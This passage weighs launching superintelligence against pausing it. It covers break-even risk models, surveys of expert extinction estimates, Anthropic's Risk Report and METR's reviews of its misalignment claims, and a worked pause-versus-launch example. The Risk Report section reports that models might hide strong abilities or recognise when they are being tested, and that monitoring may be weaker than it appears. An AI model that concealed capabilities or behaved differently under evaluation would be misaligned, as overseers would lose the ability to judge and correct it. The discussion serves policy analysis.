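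Specialised tools have dangers of their own. Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but in one respect safer than a pet tiger. Knowledge that helps a scientist design a treatment can help someone else cause harm, and Sandberg warns that AI-supported genomics and automated laboratories may put dangerous biology within reach of more people. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on which powerful models developers release publicly, because users can usually remove the safeguards. But AlphaFold has been so useful to researchers in large part because access is free. Sandberg favours better screening of synthetic DNA orders, along with vaccines that work against whole classes of pathogen. Medical AI could speed up the development of those vaccines and so reduce some of the danger it creates.

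How well people control misuse could decide which route is safer. If specialised tools added a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, the total risk over twenty years would be about 2%. If they added 1% a year, the total would be about 18%, higher than the risk from a single launch of superintelligence that had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from either route. General models can also help people misuse biology, so giving up specialised tools would not remove the danger.

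### How much of the gain, and how much later

How much specialised tools affect the case for haste depends mostly on whether they could slow ageing. The table applies Bostrom's assumptions to different results from these tools. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left with no new technology and 1,400 once ageing ends, and that they die at a rate of 2.5% a year until then. The last column gives the highest risk of extinction at which launching superintelligence now would still be better than relying on the tools, assuming the tools are safe. These calculations are new, and their probabilities and dates are only illustrations.

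| What the tools achieve | Average years left | Break-even risk of launching now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 97% |
| Halve death rates at every age | 48 | 97% |
| 10% chance of ending ageing in 20 years | 122 | 91% |
| Certain to end ageing in 50 years | 430 | 69% |
| 50% chance of ending ageing in 20 years | 452 | 68% |
| Certain to end ageing in 20 years | 865 | 38% |

Even tools that halved death rates would add only eight years of life on average, or 0.6% of the 1,360 that Bostrom expects superintelligence to add, so they would barely change the break-even risk. If superintelligence would raise average remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same tools would provide 40% of the gain and lower the break-even risk from 33% to 20%.

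Tools that ended ageing would remove most of the reason to hurry, even if they took twenty years. The 38% in the last row is probably too high, because Bostrom's death rate is about three times the real one. At the real rate of 0.8% a year, the figure is about 13%.

Jones's model gives a similar result. With γ at 2, his planner accepts a 29% risk of extinction for an AI that raises growth to 10% and doubles life expectancy. If specialised medicine could double life expectancy without that AI, faster growth would be the only remaining gain, and the planner would accept a risk of only about 4%. If specialised medicine added just ten years to the model's 100-year life expectancy, the planner would still accept a risk of about 26%.

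In Bostrom's main example, waiting 7.3 years for safety research before launching superintelligence is better than launching now, and gives people alive today 1,059 more years on average. Tools that were certain to end ageing would match that only if they did so within about 11.5 years. On those assumptions, people who consider only their own lifespan could still prefer a well-timed launch to a slower but safer route.

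But they don't have to commit to either at the start. Researchers can develop medical tools while others work on making superintelligence safe. If the tools lower death rates, the best date to launch superintelligence moves later, and if they don't, people can still launch it once the risk has fallen. A commenter on *The costs of caution* suggests raising human intelligence with drugs or other biotechnology instead, and accepts that this would take much longer.

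Anyone who wants to justify haste on medical grounds therefore has to show both that superintelligence would greatly slow ageing and that safer tools probably would not do so within the next few decades. Amodei argues for the first claim in his essay. The second is much harder to judge, because nobody yet knows how many separate processes a treatment for ageing would have to control.

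## Deciding when nobody knows the probabilities

A break-even risk is useful only to someone who can tell whether the actual risk is above or below it. The break-even risks in Jones's and Bostrom's models range from about 2% to 97%, depending mostly on how much longer people would live. Experts' estimates of the actual risk cover nearly the same range, so governments and companies have to choose without agreed probabilities.

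### How far the estimates diverge

The most quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They answered in October 2023, so their views are three years old. About 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of those who thought so still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more.

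The wording of the questions strongly affected the answers. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group's median was 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Respondents also gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for every job only by 2116, though jobs consist of tasks. If rephrasing a question moves their forecasts by 69 years, respondents probably don't have precise probabilities in mind.

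Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the criticism that asking about extinction encourages people to take it seriously. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not the main answer, according to the team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that are already happening. But the answers to the open question are a reason not to read the first survey as showing that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

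Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's answers to a version of the 5% question averaged 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the kind of person who attends such an event. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to basic concepts of AI safety. That may partly explain their low estimates, but people who study AI safety often do so because they were already worried.

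The newest study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 5% question. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect what people have written, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may therefore wrongly conclude that people agree on it.

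Several people who build these systems have given figures of 10% or more. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% at least, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a similar estimate from September 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei at 10–25% and Bengio at 20%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). These people know the technology well, but they chose to speak out, so they may not be typical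 of their colleagues.

Some of the divergence comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. "Catastrophic" can mean something far less severe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual, but such an outcome could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but it is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population, so those percentages are unsuitable for a model of extinction.

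Estimates also assume different policies. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers go at full speed, while the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds a model on each figure. If a race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a common rule for all developers lowers this to 5.8%, and if the race has a 25% chance, the rule lowers it to 3.8%. Two forecasters who disagree by 50 points about a race would then disagree by only two points about coordinated development. This result depends on the paper's assumptions about how effective safety work is, but it suggests that some forecasters disagree about how dangerous AI is because they expect people to build it in different ways.

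*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey about policy rather than probabilities. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that view whether they put the risk at 2% or 40%, so the result can't narrow the range of risk estimates, but it suggests that researchers can agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk.

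### What an outside review could establish

A developer can examine its existing systems instead of relying on surveys of opinion about future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a chain of claims that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Two of these claims are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and is still unknown to the company.

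Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

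Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company also had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November with much more access to the company's data. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

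If today's models are safe mainly because they can't do enough harm, their safety is little evidence that superintelligence would be safe, and it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its argument, that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes.

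The reviews also contain no number to compare with a break-even risk. One reader could take "low" to mean one in a million and another could take it to mean 2%, and a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

### Why the gains and the risks need a joint estimate

Jones observes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the possibilities of enormous gains and existential risk are correlated, because the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. A system too weak to threaten anyone is probably too weak to end ageing. People therefore can't multiply a risk estimate from one source by a benefit estimate from another.

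Experts' forecasts are easy to combine carelessly because the experts are often imagining different technologies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares economic forecasts that range from a slight gain to explosive growth, along with one in which humanity dies out. It attributes most of the spread to a disagreement about AGI, which AI researchers tend to expect and most economists don't. Someone who combined a low risk estimate from a person who expects modest AI with a 1,400-year lifespan from a person who expects superintelligence would be describing a future that neither of them predicts.

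The correlation between gains and risk is not perfect, because an aligned superintelligence would bring large gains at little risk. Safety research aims for that outcome. But anyone who expects those gains has to base a low risk estimate on evidence about alignment, not on doubts that AI will ever become powerful.

### Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

Jones's and Bostrom's models both maximise expected value, so they need a probability for every outcome. Without these probabilities, the rule gives no answer, and if they are invented, the answer only looks precise. Defenders of the rule reply that a government that permits a launch is already acting as if the risk were below some level, and that others can challenge that level only if the government states it. This is a good reason to calculate how likely a disaster would have to be before a different option became better,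 but it doesn't justify trusting anyone's estimate of how likely the disaster is.

People can apply the precautionary principle without knowing any probabilities. Its strong form forbids anything that might cause grave harm until its promoters have shown that it is safe. The call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree on its safety follows this form. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), objects that the strong form can forbid every option, including doing nothing, because any of them might cause grave harm. A ban on superintelligence might prevent medical advances that would have saved hundreds of millions of lives, so the principle also forbids the ban until its supporters have shown that it is safe. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by considering only one of the dangers.

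Restricting the principle to extinction removes much of the problem, since ageing kills individuals without ending humanity. But an engineered pandemic might also end humanity, and if superintelligence would help prevent one, a principle that forbids any risk of extinction still forbids both building superintelligence and not building it.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a rule that also ignores probabilities but never forbids every option. The decision-maker works out each option's *regret* in each scenario, which is how far its result falls short of the best available in that scenario, and then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. But a scenario counts equally whether its probability is one in a million or one in two, so whoever draws up the list of scenarios can decide the result by adding an extreme one.

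Another approach is to keep options open when a harm is irreversible. Jones cites a 2023 paper in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and harms if the harms are partly irreversible. Delay lets people learn about the harms before causing ones they can't undo.

Waiting for information is worthwhile only if some possible finding would change the decision. Suppose a successful launch would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 60, and the risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. Launching now gives an average of 47.4 years. If a year of testing would reveal the true risk, launching only at 2% would raise the average to 49.2 years, even after allowing for the people who die during that year. But if a successful launch gave 1,400 years, someone maximising expected years would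 launch at either risk, so the test wouldn't affect the decision and the delay would lower the average by about 26 years.

The main objection to this approach is that a pause also does irreversible harm. It preserves humanity's options, but a later treatment can't bring back people who died during the delay.

All these approaches assume that people can describe what each option might lead to. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), asks what to do when they can't. Helping a stranger across the road could, by some chain of accidents, cause a disaster a century later, but it could just as easily prevent one. Greaves thinks people may ignore such possibilities because they have no reason to expect one more than the other. In harder cases, which she calls *complex cluelessness*, people have real reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. For example, a pause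 in AI development would give safety researchers time, but it might also drive the work into secret military projects, and people can't assume these effects cancel out just because they don't know how large each one is.

One can represent this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. An option is then clearly better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. When the range is wide, often no option meets that standard.

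### A worked assessment

The following example applies these rules to one decision, using illustrative numbers and counting only years lived by people now alive. In it, launching superintelligence today has either a 2% or a 40% chance of killing everyone, and nobody knows which. A five-year pause for safety work would cut the risk by three quarters, to 0.5% or 10%. The example also uses Bostrom's figures of a 2.5% annual death rate before launch and an average of 40 years of life left without superintelligence or 1,400 with it.

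By the end of the pause, 88.25% of people would still be alive, and the average person would have lived 4.7 of the five years. If the risk is low, pausing yields 4.7 + 0.8825 × 0.995 × 1,400, or about 1,234 years, while launching now yields 0.98 × 1,400, or 1,372 years.

| Option | Years if the risk is low | Years if the risk is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,372 | 840 | 277 |
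| Pause for five years, then launch | 1,234 | 1,117 | 138 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 1,332 |

Pausing has the smallest worst-case regret. Launching now gives people 277 fewer years than pausing if the risk is high, while pausing gives them 138 fewer years than launching now if the risk is low. A strict precautionary principle would rule out both because either might kill everyone, leaving only the option that gives by far the fewest years.

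Expected value favours the pause only if the chance of the high-risk case is above 138 / (138 + 277), or about 33%. The regret rule would recommend pausing even if that chance were only 1%, although launching now would then give 134 more years on average. The rule's recommendation also depends on which scenarios are listed. If the higher risk were 20% instead of 40%, and the pause cut it to 5%, the largest regret from launching now would fall to 58 years, and the rule would recommend launching.

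Because the pause removes the same share of the risk in both cases, the expected values depend only on the average risk. Pausing is better whenever that average is above about 15%, the average given by a 33% chance of the high risk and a 67% chance of the low one. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a planner would launch using the median but pause using the mean. The mean is the better choice if every respondent is equally likely to be right, because the median ignores how high the highest estimates are. But neither figure really fits, because the survey asked about all future AI advances, not about a launch today.

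Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which disagreements matter.

| Assumptions | Pausing is better if the chance of the high-risk case is above |
|---|---|
| Main example | 33% |
| Success gives 60 years instead of 1,400 | 8% |
| People die at the actual rate of 0.8% a year during the pause | 7% |
| Ten future generations also count | 20% |
| The pause removes only a quarter of the risk | 84% |
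| Success gives 60 years if the risk is low and 1,400 if it is high | 0.5% |

Bostrom's high death rate again makes a large difference. With the actual rate, pausing is better if the average risk is above about 4.7%, so it would be slightly better even at the survey's median.

The last row applies Jones's point about correlation. If AI is safe only when it is too weak to extend life much, launching early gains only about 1.4 years in the low-risk case but still loses 277 years in the high-risk case. Under that assumption, nearly any chance of the high risk justifies the pause.

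The best argument for launching now is in the row above it. If five years of research would remove just a quarter of the risk, pausing is better only for someone who is at least 84% confident that the risk is high. Supporters of a pause therefore need evidence both that AI is dangerous and that the extra time would make it much safer.

A range of probabilities is enough to decide some of these versions but not others. Someone who can say only that the high-risk case has a 10% to 60% chance can't decide the main example, because the break-even chance of 33% lies inside that range. If success gives 60 years, the break-even chance is 8%, which is below the whole range, so that person should pause and doesn't need to narrow the range first.

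### Where the forecast enters

The example has assumed that everyone observes the pause. Let *q* be the chance that the pause fails and a less careful developer launches at once, with a 5% or 50% risk of killing everyone. That launch would yield 1,330 or 700 years. If the low-risk and high-risk cases are equally likely, launching now yields 1,106 years on average, a pause that holds yields 1,175 and a pause that fails yields 1,015. Attempting the pause is better if

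(1 − *q*) × 1,175 + *q* × 1,015 > 1,106, or *q* < 43%.

The forecast enters the judgement as the probability that an option will work. It doesn't change how good a long life is or how bad extinction would be. Two people could agree on how good or bad every outcome in the example is, but if one put *q* at 20% and the other at 90%, the first should attempt the pause and the second should launch.

| Chance of the high-risk case | Attempting the pause is better if *q* is below |
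|---|---|
| 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 100% | 66% |

Even someone certain that the risk is 40% should not attempt a pause that is more than about two thirds likely to fail in this way. But this assumes the first developer is safer than its rival. If its own launch had the same 5% or 50% risk, launching now would yield only 1,015 years at even odds, and attempting the pause would be better for any *q* below 100%. A developer who wants to launch first because others would be more reckless therefore has to show that they would be, and each developer may believe this about the others.

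The inevitability of superintelligence is different from *q*, because it requires arrival by some date to be very likely under every feasible policy. In the example, people launch superintelligence within five years whether the pause holds or not. Superintelligence could be inevitable by 2045 even if *q* were close to zero. The AI Futures Project holds a view of this kind. We therefore learn little about *q* from evidence that important inventions eventually arrive, because *q* depends on who could break an agreement in the next few years and whether anyone would notice.

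The US Treasury puts *q* very high. Axios quotes its objection to a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That predicts China's choice, which diplomacy might change. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, asked 350 experts how widely the ability to develop the most advanced AI will have spread by 2035. About 46% expected a few actors to keep it to themselves, and 54% expected it to reach dozens of states and other groups. An agreement among a few developers would be easier to monitor, so a pause may be more likely to hold if it comes early.

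People can also work on lowering *q* before they decide whether to pause. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow development everywhere at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. In the example, with even odds, each ten-point reduction in *q* adds 16 years per person to the value of attempting a pause. The tools would be worth having even for someone who would launch today because a pause is 60% likely to fail, since they might lower *q* enough to make a pause worth attempting.

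### A checklist

The same questions apply to any proposal to speed up or delay advanced AI.

1. What are the options? "Build it" and "never build it" are rarely the only ones. A fixed pause, a slower schedule and a launch that depends on test results all belong on the list if someone could carry them out.
2. What is the baseline? It should include the people who will die of ordinary causes in the meantime, the other dangers humanity faces, and what rival developers will do.
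3. Who counts? An answer for people now alive may not suit the oldest or the youngest of them, and it may change if future generations count too.
4. Which benefits can people get separately? Only the gains that need the dangerous system can justify its risk.
5. Do the estimates of risk and benefit describe the same AI, built under the same policy? If not, nobody should combine them.
6. What can people reverse? They can end a pause if the laws behind it allow them to, but they can't undo extinction or the deaths that occur while they wait.
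7. What would change the verdict? The answer should name a figure and the evidence that would move it. In the worked example, good evidence that five years of safety research would remove only a quarter of the risk would turn a narrow case for pausing into a case for launching.
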